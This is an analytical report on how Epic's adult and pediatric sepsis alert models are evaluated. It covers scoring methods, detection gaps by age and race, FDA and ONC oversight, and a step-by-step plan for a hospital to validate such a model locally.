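The lead times in the table look long, and the last row is more useful because it shows them relative to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before those orders, the AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03, a much smaller drop than the first model's.

But these medians cover only the cases the model caught, and they measure time from the first alert, however early it came. In Oregon, a quarter of the successful alerts came more than 81 hours before sepsis began. An alert three days ahead may be due to an illness that has little to do with the later infection, but it still counts as an early detection. At Emory, where most sepsis began in the emergency department, the median lead over clinicians was 1.4 hours.

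Dutta and colleagues also report that version 2 did about as well before staff acted as after. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, this result was nearly guaranteed. They dated the onset of sepsis to the first culture or antibiotic and had already excluded all later scores, so applying a cutoff at that same point could remove almost no scores. The first lactate order is a more informative cutoff, because it doesn't set the onset and was the most common first sign of suspicion at Michigan. When the researchers kept only scores from before that order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The lower figure is still far above chance, but the drop doesn't fit their conclusion that performance held up before clinicians recognized sepsis.

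### One patient with many scores

Version 2 computes a new score every 15 minutes, so researchers have to decide whether to evaluate its performance per patient or per score. Suppose a patient gets one score an hour for 24 hours, and sepsis begins just after the last one. Her scores reach the threshold of 25 at hours 1, 2, 3, 15, 16, 20 and 22.

In *patient-level* scoring, researchers look for the highest score in some period before sepsis, for instance the last eight hours. Hers was above 25, so she counts as one caught case, with no false alarms. In *prediction-level* scoring, each score is a separate prediction that sepsis will or won't begin within the next eight hours:

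| | Sepsis within eight hours | No sepsis within eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 25 or more | 2 | 5 |
| Score below 25 | 6 | 11 |

By this count, the model alerted at two of eight chances to warn about her, a sensitivity of 25%, and five of its seven alerts were false. A nurse experiences the model this second way, seeing one alert at a time without knowing what will happen later.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* compares the two methods on the same patients. The researchers tested the standard form of version 2, without local retraining, in three Massachusetts hospitals where staff did not see the scores. The AUROC was 0.86 at the patient level and 0.62 at the prediction level. The positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to about 4%, which means the number of false alerts for each true one rose from six to 24.

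Much of the gap comes from an uneven comparison. For a patient with sepsis, the patient-level method used the highest score in the last eight hours and ignored earlier false alarms. For a patient without sepsis, it used the highest score of the whole stay. The median stay was 4.7 hours for patients without sepsis and 6.8 days for patients with it. A patient who goes home after five hours has little time to trigger a false alarm, so the model appears to separate the two groups well. The same effect may have made the model look better at Emory and MetroHealth, where the median patient received 16 and 11 scores, compared with 93 at Michigan.

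But 0.62 is lower than usual for a prediction-level result. Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 within eight. Both groups tested retrained models, which may explain part of the difference, but the method probably explains more. The 0.62 is an average of AUROCs calculated separately for each hour after admission, so patients were compared only with others who had been in the hospital equally long. When all the scores are pooled instead, a model gets credit for giving high scores to new arrivals, among whom most sepsis occurs. Nearly three quarters of the cases in the Massachusetts study began within 12 hours. The hourly figure better reflects the choice staff face among the patients in front of them.

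When the researchers silenced alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, close to chance. The invented patient shows how muting can do this. Her alert at hour 1 would silence those at hours 2 and 3, and her alert at hour 15 would silence those at hours 16, 20 and 22. Staff would see two alerts that were false by the eight-hour rule and miss the two that came close to sepsis. The calculation ignores that the alert at hour 15 might still lead a nurse to keep watching her. Hospitals that mute alerts to reduce staff fatigue should still check which alerts staff no longer see.

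For the cases that the model flagged in advance in that study, the median lead time was two hours.

### What carries over to children

An alert can come after treatment has started in a patient of any age. If the October 2026 study counted every alert during a visit as a catch, staff may already have been treating some of the children in the third of cases that Epic's pediatric model caught. The share of cases that an alert could have helped would then be smaller. Researchers can check this by comparing stored scores with order times, as Kamran and colleagues did.

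There may be less opportunity to alert clinicians early when the patient is a child. Joseph and Kaplan note that clinicians at the bedside can often readily see that a child has sepsis. According to PECARN, most screening tools are meant to detect children who already have sepsis or in whom staff already suspect an infection.

Leakage may happen differently in Epic's pediatric model. If the model only adds up points, as Atlanta's tool appears to, it can't learn from clinicians' habits as a trained model can, but it still depends on clinicians to order tests such as lactate.

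The accuracy figures for Epic's adult models don't apply to the pediatric model. The adult models use different software and were trained on data from adults, whose normal heart rate and blood pressure vary much less with age than children's do. Sepsis is also far rarer in children's emergency departments, so the same sensitivity and specificity would give a much lower positive predictive value there.

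A pediatric model might benefit from being used in the emergency department. Dutta and colleagues found that version 2 of the adult model predicted sepsis within eight hours best there, with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Children's emergency visits are also usually short, so each child gets fewer scores and has fewer chances of a repeated false alarm. But large children's hospitals treat many children with cancer or several chronic conditions, and the first adult model did worse where such patients were common, though nobody has shown that the same holds for children.

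*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reported that only 0.7% of hospitalizations of adults under 34 involved sepsis. The model ranked these patients as well as it ranked the whole group, with an AUROC of 0.87, but at the shared threshold of 25 it caught only 35% of their sepsis cases, compared with 67% among patients over 69. The 35% is imprecise because it is based on only 54 cases, and a lower threshold for the younger patients would have caught more. A pediatric model that uses one threshold from infancy to age 17 could have the same problem, even if it ranks children of each age well.

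## Lower detection in Black children and children under five

The October 2026 study found that Epic's pediatric model had lower sensitivity among Black children and among children under five. This finding does not show whether the model raised more or fewer false alarms in these groups.

A gap by age also affects the overall detection rate, which is an average weighted by the number of cases in each group. Suppose half of the children with sepsis are under five and the model catches 25% of them. To reach 33% overall, it would have to catch 41% of the older children. A hospital with a larger share of children under five among its sepsis cases would then have a lower overall rate with the same software. Children aged 1 to 4 were the largest age group among publicly insured children hospitalized with sepsis, accounting for 23.8% of episodes, according to CIDRAP.

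### How uncertain a figure for one group is

For a sensitivity p measured on n sepsis cases, the 95% confidence interval is roughly p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

| Cases found | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 40 | 30% | 16% to 44% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 21% to 39% |
| 120 of 400 | 30% | 26% to 34% |

Even very large studies have few sepsis cases in each group. The test data for the PECARN models included about 2,660 cases, so a group that made up a tenth of them would have about 266.

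A comparison between two groups is even less certain, because both figures can be off. If a model catches 30 of 100 Black children with sepsis and 40 of 100 White children, the gap is 10 percentage points, but its interval runs from 3 points higher in Black children to 23 points higher in White children. Checking whether the two groups' intervals overlap is too strict a test. If a model catches 120 of 400 in one group (26% to 34%) and 152 of 400 in the other (33% to 43%), the intervals overlap slightly, but the interval for the gap runs from about 1.5 to 14.5 points and excludes zero.

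A team that compares ten independent pairs of groups has a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap when none exists. A gap is more convincing if the researchers chose the groups in advance or if it appears again at another hospital.

### Why race and age belong in the same table

A gap by race can be a gap by age in disguise. In this invented example, the model is equally good for Black and White children of the same age:

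| | Under five | Five and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black children with sepsis | 14 of 70 caught (20%) | 12 of 30 (40%) | 26 of 100 (26%) |
| White children with sepsis | 8 of 40 caught (20%) | 24 of 60 (40%) | 32 of 100 (32%) |

The six-point gap in the last column arises only because a larger share of the Black children are under five. Fixing the model for young children would remove the gap.

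A model might also work equally well for older children of both races and fail mainly on Black babies, which would make both the race gap and the age gap look moderate. Only results broken down by race and age together would reveal the problem, but those groups are also the smallest. With 40 cases in a group, if the measured sensitivity is 30%, the true value could easily be 16% or 44%.

### Low scores or poor ranking

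A model can miss more cases in one group because all the group's scores run low, or because it is worse at telling sick children from well ones in that group. The remedies differ. Here are three invented groups:

| | Threshold of 8: sensitivity | Threshold of 8: false alarm rate | Threshold of 6: sensitivity | Threshold of 6: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 40% | 1% | 60% | 4% |
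| Every score 2 points lower | 20% | 0.2% | 40% | 1% |
| Poorer ranking | 20% | 1% | 40% | 5% |

If every score in a group is 2 points lower, a threshold of 6 gives that group exactly the results that the comparison group gets at 8. The AUROC is the same in both groups, so a fairness check based only on AUROC would miss the difference. If the model instead ranks a group's patients less accurately, a lower threshold raises sensitivity to 40% but produces five times as many false alarms.

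Epic's second adult model showed something like the low-score pattern among adults under 34. It ranked them well but often missed them at the shared threshold. The pediatric model's false alarm rates by race and age would help show which pattern applies to it.

### Why the model might miss more young children

The following explanations for the lower sensitivity of Epic's pediatric model in these groups are all conjecture, although evidence from other models and other patients makes some of them more plausible.

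Normal pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure change with age, but judging all ages by one cutoff would tend to raise detection in children under five, so it is unlikely to explain the lower rate. A pulse cutoff suited to teenagers would count nearly every baby as abnormal, and the model would flag more of the babies with sepsis along with many healthy ones.

A subtler error, using one pulse cutoff for too wide an age range, could lower the sensitivity. If a tool gives points for a pulse above 180 in any child under five, the cutoff might suit a newborn, but a four-year-old with a worrying pulse of 165 would get no points. A trained model may instead learn to give pulse little weight in toddlers, because many toddlers with a fast pulse have a minor fever and go home well. A septic toddler would then need other abnormal findings to reach the threshold.

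Developers already have ways to account for age in their models. *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis* adjusted vital signs for age before entering them into the models. Ehwerhemuepha and colleagues instead included the child's age as an input to their triage model, and age was among the most important predictors, along with heart rate, temperature and systolic blood pressure.

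Missing measurements are another plausible cause. It is hard to take the blood pressure of a toddler who won't keep still, and drawing blood from a small child is difficult and painful, so staff may do both less often. Without those results, the model would give lower scores to young children both with and without sepsis, so it would catch fewer cases and raise fewer false alarms.

Young children's symptoms are also harder to interpret. A two-year-old can't describe pain or confusion and may cry from hunger, fear or septic shock. If sick and well toddlers have similar charts, the model will distinguish them poorly at any threshold.

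Finally, Epic's training data may contain too few young children. *Pediatric Severe Sepsis Prediction Using Machine Learning* (2019) describes an early model built on 9,486 hospital stays at the University of California, San Francisco. The data included nobody under two, although sepsis is most common in infants. Only 101 children had severe sepsis, and 29 of them were aged 2 to 5, which is too few to show reliably how sepsis looks at that age. Epic's model may have been trained on much better data, or it may be a points-based score that needed no training data.

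### Why it might miss more Black children

Staff decisions could produce a gap in detection even if the software never uses race. If nurses judge Black children to be less urgent, those children wait longer and have fewer repeated vital signs and blood tests in their charts when the software calculates a score. The nearest evidence concerns insurance. CIDRAP reports that earlier research linked Medicaid, the public program that covers nearly half of US children, to higher odds of emergency departments misdiagnosing children's sepsis. Insurance is a poor stand-in for race, but the link suggests that emergency departments don't recognize sepsis equally well in all children.

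Pulse oximeters could also contribute. They estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a finger or toe, and they overestimate it more often on dark skin. If a tool gives points for a reading below 92%, a child whose true level is 90% but whose oximeter shows 94% gets none. This can explain only part of a gap, because many children with sepsis don't have low oxygen. The Phoenix criteria also use oximeter readings, so in a study based on Phoenix, the same error could keep the child from being counted as a case. The model's failure to detect that child would then not lower its measured sensitivity. Skin signs that staff check for, such as paleness or slow capillary refill, are also harder to see on dark skin.

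The model may also have learned from biased labels. Suppose that staff recognize sepsis in 85 of 100 septic White children and 70 of 100 septic Black children. If the training labels come from diagnoses, the other 15 White children and 30 Black children are labeled as not having sepsis, and the model learns to give low scores to charts like theirs. Such errors could be common, since doctors' diagnoses and written criteria often disagreed in the intensive care study that Abdulrahman and colleagues cite.

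If race isn't an input, two children with identical charts get identical scores, so biased labels can lower Black children's scores only if their charts differ from White children's, for example in which tests staff ordered. A points tool can't acquire this bias. Biased labels can also hide a gap in detection. If a study takes its sepsis cases from diagnoses, it leaves out the 30 Black children whom staff overlooked and doesn't count the model's failure to flag them.

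The gap might also come from where children are treated. Wong and colleagues found that the accuracy of Epic's second adult model varied widely between health systems. If the pediatric model varies as much, and Black children more often go to hospitals where it is less accurate, the combined data will show a racial gap even if no single hospital has one. The adult model had no large unexplained differences by race, though, so a racial gap isn't inevitable in Epic's products.

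Illnesses also differ between groups. In the United States, sickle cell disease affects mostly Black children. It makes serious infections more likely, so doctors treat any fever in these children as an emergency, often with blood cultures and antibiotics right away. Those orders could cause a child to be counted as a case before the chart contains enough abnormal findings to trigger an alert.

Researchers with access to the stored scores and charts could test most of these explanations:

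| Possible cause | What the data would show |
|---|---|
| Age bands that are too wide | Sensitivity changes abruptly at the ages where the cutoffs change |
| Missing tests or vital signs | The gap shrinks among children with complete charts |
| Inaccurate oximeters | The gap is largest among children with breathing problems and shrinks when blood samples replace oximeter readings |
| Biased labels | The gap is larger when reviewers who don't know the original diagnosis decide who had sepsis |
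| Different hospitals | The gap disappears when researchers compare children within each hospital |
| Different illnesses | The gap shrinks among children with similar conditions |

### Unequal outcomes

Missing more sepsis in one group would be especially harmful if that group already fares worse. The evidence is mixed on whether Black children with sepsis die more often than White children. *Racial Inequities in Sepsis Mortality Among Children in the United States* (Moorthy, Young and Smith, 2023) found similar death rates nationally, with a Black-to-White mortality ratio of 1.02 (interval 0.96 to 1.07). In the South, however, 7.3% of Black children with sepsis died in the hospital, compared with 6.4% of White children.

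Michael Stroud, a pediatric critical care physician at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, and his colleagues found higher mortality among Black children, according to the medical news site MDedge. The only other difference was that the Black children who died had spent longer in the hospital and in intensive care. That makes it less likely that hospitals gave them less care, but it doesn't rule out late recognition of sepsis. Stroud's team called for research into conscious and unconscious bias, socioeconomic factors and genetic predisposition.

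A fairness check that compared only Black and White children would miss some of the largest differences in sepsis deaths. Moorthy and colleagues found that 12.6% of Asian and Pacific Islander children with sepsis died in the Midwest and 12.0% in the South, more than in any other racial group in those regions. In the Midwest, 6.9% of Hispanic children died, compared with 5.4% of White children. Uninsured children were 24% more likely to die than privately insured children.

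The 2026 study of publicly insured children that CIDRAP describes used Medicaid data from 2021 to 2023. Children died within 30 days in 1,562 of 40,524 episodes of sepsis that began outside the hospital (3.9%). The rate was 4.9% for children with complex chronic conditions and 1.3% for the others. Together, these rates imply that about 72% of the episodes involved a child with such a condition. A difference in chronic illness between two racial groups could therefore create a gap in deaths or hide one. The odds of death were also 24% lower in regions with a children's hospital. Most children with sepsis that began outside the hospital first go to a community emergency department, so a model's results at large children's hospitals may not show how well it works where many of these children first seek care.

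None of these studies measured the effect of an alert, but an alert could help both Black and White children while widening a gap between them. For example, if each flagged child got antibiotics 30 minutes sooner, and the model flagged 35% of White children with sepsis and 25% of Black children, the average gain would be 10.5 minutes for White children and 7.5 minutes for Black children. The gap would grow by three minutes.

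### PECARN's fairness analysis

The PECARN models appear to perform more evenly across groups. *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis* reports similar performance across every demographic characteristic except insurance. The AUROC was higher for children on Medicaid than for those with commercial insurance, even though children on Medicaid have higher odds of misdiagnosis.

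The reason for the better result is unclear. Chronic disease is more common among children on Medicaid, and medical complexity was one of the models' predictors, so septic children in this group may have been easier to identify. Alternatively, families on Medicaid may bring in more children with minor illnesses, whom any model can easily rank as low risk.

The analysis is encouraging because it suggests that a model can use ordinary emergency records without large differences in how well it ranks the children within each group. It doesn't contradict the finding about Epic's model, since groups with similar AUROCs can still have unequal sensitivity at a shared threshold, as in the invented groups above. Comparing sensitivity in each group would be fairer. The gaps in Epic's model might also be largest among children the PECARN study excluded, such as the youngest babies and those who already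 had sepsis.

### What hospitals and Epic could change

The quickest remedy for the age gap is a lower threshold for young children. How many false alarms this would add depends on whether their scores are generally low or the model ranks them poorly. Atlanta's figures allow a rough estimate. Lowering its threshold from 8 to 6 for everyone would have found 83 more cases and added 3,179 false alarms. If half of each involved children under five, lowering it only for them would have found about 41 more cases and added about 1,590 false alarms, or 38 per case. Staff already use different normal ranges for different ages, so few would object in principle to different thresholds.

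A separate threshold for Black children is much harder to defend. It might equalize sensitivity, but it would probably expose more healthy Black children to needless blood tests and antibiotics. It would also treat race as a medical fact when the cause of the lower detection may be a missing test or a faulty reading. In recent years, US medicine has removed race from formulas such as the standard estimate of kidney function. If the cause is missing tests, a rule that prompts staff to complete the chart would help children of any race whose tests are missing.

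No threshold can make groups equal on every measure if sepsis is more common in one of them. Suppose 0.5% of visits by younger children and 0.25% of visits by older children involve sepsis. With a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 99% in both groups, about 14% of alerts for younger children are correct, compared with 8% for older children. To equalize the share of correct alerts, the hospital would have to accept unequal sensitivity or specificity. For a dangerous and treatable illness, it makes sense to prioritize sensitivity and then check that no group has an unreasonable number of false alarms.

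Epic could also build separate models for different age groups. Each could weight pulse and blood pressure appropriately for that age, but would be trained on fewer cases. Dividing the 351 sepsis cases in Atlanta's figures equally among three age groups, for example, would leave about 117 for each model. A single model with age as an input can apply patterns found at one age to others, so separate models make most sense for newborns, whose illnesses differ most from those of older children.

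Retraining on local patients could help if the gap comes from differences between hospitals, but not if the local labels are biased, because the new model will learn the same mistakes. To avoid this, a hospital would need clinicians to review charts, including those of children never diagnosed with sepsis. Reviewers would have to read hundreds of charts to find one overlooked case unless they focused on children who returned to the hospital or went to intensive care.

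Better measurement would help clinicians as well as the software, but it takes time. If nurses spent two extra minutes on blood pressure at each of the 331,061 later visits in *Early clinical evaluation*, that would take about 11,000 hours, nearly all of it spent on children without sepsis. A hospital could limit the extra measurements to children whose scores fall just short of the threshold and whose charts lack a key measurement, since one more abnormal finding could trigger an alert. For children with dark skin and a borderline oxygen reading, staff could check the oxygen level with a blood sample, though this would mean another needle stick.

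## Who checks a sepsis model before and after a hospital turns it on

A hospital can correct a gap between groups of children only after somebody has measured it. The vendor makes the first measurements of a proprietary model, and a hospital can turn the model on before any outside researcher has published a test of it.

Epic released its second adult model in 2022, but Wong and colleagues published the first outside test at several health systems only in February 2026, when hundreds of hospitals were already using the model. They cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with Epic as the source for the company's own accuracy figures, AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Those figures held up fairly well in the outside test, but Epic's figures for its first adult model had not held up in Michigan. A hospital choosing software in 2022 could not have known whether the figures for the second model would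 hold up.

Other developers' sepsis models can also score lower in later use. *Transforming sepsis management* (Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues, 2025) lists an AUROC of 0.97 for TREWS, a rival adult system, in its developers' data and 0.88 in later use at five hospitals.

Several organizations check some part of a sepsis model:

| | What it can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Accuracy on records from its test hospitals | Accuracy at a new hospital |
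| Hospital | Accuracy, workload and response among its own patients | Whatever it lacks the staff or cases to measure |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Safety and effectiveness of software that counts as a medical device | How each hospital sets up the alert |
| ONC, the health information technology office | Whether record software meets certification criteria | Whether a model is accurate enough to use |

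### When a sepsis alert counts as a medical device

Since 2016, US law has exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), explains the four conditions that software must all meet to be exempt. An alert that works from a child's chart meets only two of them.

| Condition for the exemption | Sepsis alert based on the chart |
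|---|---|
| The software does not analyze medical images, signals or patterns in repeated measurements | Met; routine vital signs taken at separate visits generally don't count as a pattern |
| It displays or analyzes ordinary medical information | Met |
| It offers clinicians recommendations, not a specific diagnosis or instruction | Not met |
| Clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software | Not met, because the decision is urgent |

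The FDA officials give a nearly identical example of a device: software that analyzes a patient's medical information to detect a life-threatening condition, "such as stroke or sepsis," and alerts a clinician. A tool that also analyzed a continuous feed from a heart monitor would probably fail the first criterion too.

In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance to consider urgency mainly under the fourth condition instead of the third. National Law Review notes that at least one passage still ties urgency to the third, perhaps by mistake. A sepsis alert fails both conditions, so the change doesn't affect it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulatory shift in the revision.

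The FDA intends to be lenient with software that fails only the third condition, if a single recommendation is clinically appropriate. A tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease can qualify for this leniency, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours, because it then also fails the fourth condition. So a vendor probably couldn't avoid regulation by calling its sepsis alert a risk score for the next few hours.

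The guidance describes how the FDA interprets the law. It doesn't show that the agency has reviewed any particular product. A hospital should ask Epic whether the FDA has cleared the pediatric model and, if so, which version and for which ages.

### The disclosure rule and its repeal

ONC's certification program is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's programs for sharing health data. According to Healthcare Business Today's *Navigating The HTI-1 Final Rule*, certified software supports care at more than 96% of hospitals. Certification therefore gives ONC leverage over nearly every hospital's records vendor.

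From January 2025, ONC required vendors that supplied predictive tools with certified software to give users a set of 31 facts about each tool, often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what these facts covered, including who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was for, what data it was trained on, and how well it performed. Vendors also had to manage each tool's risks.

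The rule set no minimum accuracy, so a vendor could have disclosed a sensitivity of 33% and kept its certification. The rule also may not have covered Epic's pediatric model. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) defines predictive tools as those that derive relationships from training or example data. Epic's pediatric tool would fall outside that definition if experts chose its points, as they may have.

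ONC has repealed the requirement, but as of early December 2026 the repeal is not yet in force. In December 2025 ONC proposed removing 34 of the program's 60 criteria, along with the model cards, as Healthcare Dive reported. The final rule, released on October 26, 2026, removes only 14 criteria and revises seven, but still eliminates the model cards. It also ends vendors' duties to manage the tools' risks and keep the disclosures up to date, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. Most of the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, and the rest on January 1, 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*.

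ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the FDA and a federal nondiscrimination rule already cover the safety of algorithms. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public commenters opposed the repeal. Some pointed out that the cards' real readers were the hospital teams that choose and oversee software. The EHR Association (2026), which represents vendors of electronic health records, welcomed several of the changes in ONC's rule but did not mention model cards.

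The commenters have the better argument about who reads the model cards. The committee deciding whether to install a model needs to know where its training data came from, even if a nurse treating a sick child doesn't. ONC's savings estimate of $1.55 billion covers the whole rule, not the cards alone, so it doesn't settle the matter.

The FDA counts sepsis alerts as devices, so the argument that it already covers safety is more convincing for them than for most decision-support tools. The nondiscrimination rule is a weaker substitute, because a model that missed two thirds of sepsis cases in every group of children would be hard to call discriminatory.

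Hospitals can still demand the same 31 facts in their contracts. Nonalgorithmic advises them to do so at purchase and with every model update. A large health system may be able to insist on this, but a small hospital has less bargaining power.

### A local check, step by step

Suppose a children's hospital has 60,000 emergency visits a year, 200 of them by children with sepsis. It is considering a model that will turn out to catch a third of these cases.

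Before seeing the model's scores, the team writes down what counts as sepsis, when it begins, and whether an alert counts as a detection if staff have already ordered antibiotics. Otherwise, they could choose the rules that make the model look best. They should also test the model against a second definition of sepsis to see whether the children it missed had failing organs or were mostly less ill.

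The team also has to look for cases that both the staff and the model missed, starting with children who died, went to intensive care or returned within a few days. If reviewers instead read 300 random charts of children not listed as septic and found no sepsis, up to 1% of such children could still have had it, or about 600 a year.

Next, the hospital runs the model silently until it has about 100 sepsis cases, which would take six months. If the model flagged 33 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the share of cases it catches would run from about 24% to 42%. The hospital would know that the model misses most cases before anyone relied on it. The silent run can also reveal technical faults, such as laboratory results that never reach the model.

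A hospital that already has a live alert can run its replacement silently, but the old alerts will still influence care. Wong and colleagues instead ran Epic's old adult model silently after the new one had gone live. They found that sepsis rates were consistent with those from before the change, which makes it less likely that the new alerts had altered who counted as septic.

The team then counts the cases caught, cases missed and false alarms at several thresholds. If a slightly lower threshold catches many more children at a tolerable workload, the vendor's suggested setting was the main problem. If most of the missed children score close to zero, the hospital needs better data or a different model. If the model reports a percentage risk, the team should also check its calibration, for example whether about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% risk develop sepsis.

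Breaking the results down by age and race takes longer. A full year might look like this:

| | Sepsis cases | Caught | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under five | 80 | 20 | 25% |
| Five and over | 120 | 47 | 39% |
| Black children | 50 | 12 | 24% |
| All other children | 150 | 55 | 37% |

The gap is 14 percentage points by age (95% interval, 1 to 27) and 13 by race (−1 to 27). The interval for race includes zero, so chance could explain that gap, and the hospital can be more confident in the age gap. Adding a second year of similar results would narrow the interval for race enough to exclude zero.

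In their fairness check, Wong and colleagues compared sepsis rates, typical scores and AUROCs across groups. A hospital that copies their method should also compare the groups' sensitivity at the alert threshold.

The nurses and doctors who will answer the alerts should help choose the threshold, because they know how many interruptions they can handle on a busy evening. They also need to know that most children with sepsis will get no alert. Faruq and Deoras warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, which grows when decisions are urgent. This bias can lead staff to overlook a problem because no alert appeared.

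That danger is greatest when a model misses most cases. In the invented hospital, 133 children with sepsis get no alert. If the missing alert delays treatment for just one in 20 of them, about seven children are worse off. To offset this, the alerts would have to speed up treatment for at least seven of the 67 flagged children, assuming the delays and the time saved are similar in length. If staff had already recognized sepsis in most of the 67, the alerts might not speed up treatment for that many.

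After launch, the hospital needs to keep counting alerts, because a change in their number gives the earliest warning of a fault. If the model wrongly flags 1% of children without sepsis, the hospital should see about 13 alerts a week, counting one per child. A week with only four would happen by chance about once in four or five years, so staff should check whether the software is still receiving data.

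Sensitivity is slower to track. With 50 sepsis cases in a quarter, the model should catch about 17, but chance could easily produce anything from 10 to 23. A rule that switched the alert off after one quarter with 12 catches would be too strict.

Before launch, the hospital should agree on what would justify switching the alert off and who can order it. A broken data feed is a clear reason. For a model with low sensitivity, another good reason would be that no child was treated earlier because of an alert in six months of use. To judge whether an alert led to earlier treatment, staff must record whether they already suspected sepsis when it appeared. A new version of the model should go through the silent test again, because its scores may no longer mean the same thing.

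### Who does these checks, and who can't

Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly introduce sepsis prediction tools without validating them internally, but they don't say what share of hospitals do this. A proper check takes considerable resources. Their own study had 16 authors, several from informatics departments, and all four health systems in it were large.

Those systems also had plenty of cases. Emory recorded 1,880 sepsis cases among adults in just two months. A hospital that treats few children has far less to work with, even if sepsis is as common there as in the invented hospital:

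| Children's emergency visits a year | Expected sepsis cases a year | Time to collect 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 200 | 6 months |
| 15,000 | 50 | 2 years |
| 3,000 | 10 | 10 years |

If the smallest hospital ran the model silently for a year and it caught 3 of 10 sepsis cases, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. More staff would not narrow that range, because the hospital sees too few children with sepsis. Ten cases are also too few to break down by age or race.

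Small hospitals can make up for having few cases by pooling their results. The four health systems in the adult study ran the same analysis separately and combined their findings without sharing any patient data. Thirty small hospitals could agree on one definition of sepsis and one version of the model, then report how many cases it caught and missed in each age group. If each hospital had ten cases a year, together they would have 300. Each would still need someone who could extract the scores and apply the definition correctly, so a university or a large children's hospital might have to write the code. Epic could also organize the project, but people outside the company should count the caught and missed cases.

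### Outside review or local responsibility

Leaving validation to hospitals makes some sense because the accuracy of Epic's adult models varied widely between health systems, so a hospital can't learn from a national test how well a model will work on its own patients. A regulator in Washington also can't judge how many false alarms a night shift can handle. Strict review could also delay improvements if a vendor needed approval before correcting a model that did badly in toddlers.

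But hospitals can take on that responsibility only if they have the means to check the model. Without a published test, each hospital has to find the same weakness itself, and those with the fewest cases may never find it. Staff who use a model also have trouble noticing its missed cases because, unlike false alarms, missed cases don't interrupt them.

Medicare's trial of AI for approving treatments shows what outside checks can reveal. In the first three months, the government sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems including late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised that to 84%, according to Nonalgorithmic. The public learned of this only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. Detecting sepsis is a very different task, but it also requires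 someone to compare the software's decisions with an independent judgment and publish the result.

There is a stronger case for requiring a published outside test of each major version than for leaving everything to hospitals. The test should report sensitivity and false alarms at the recommended threshold, broken down by age and race, and include community hospitals as well as large children's hospitals. Hospitals would still choose their own thresholds and monitor their own alerts. The test would cost money and might delay a release, but one good study could spare hundreds of hospitals from separately discovering that a model misses two thirds of cases.
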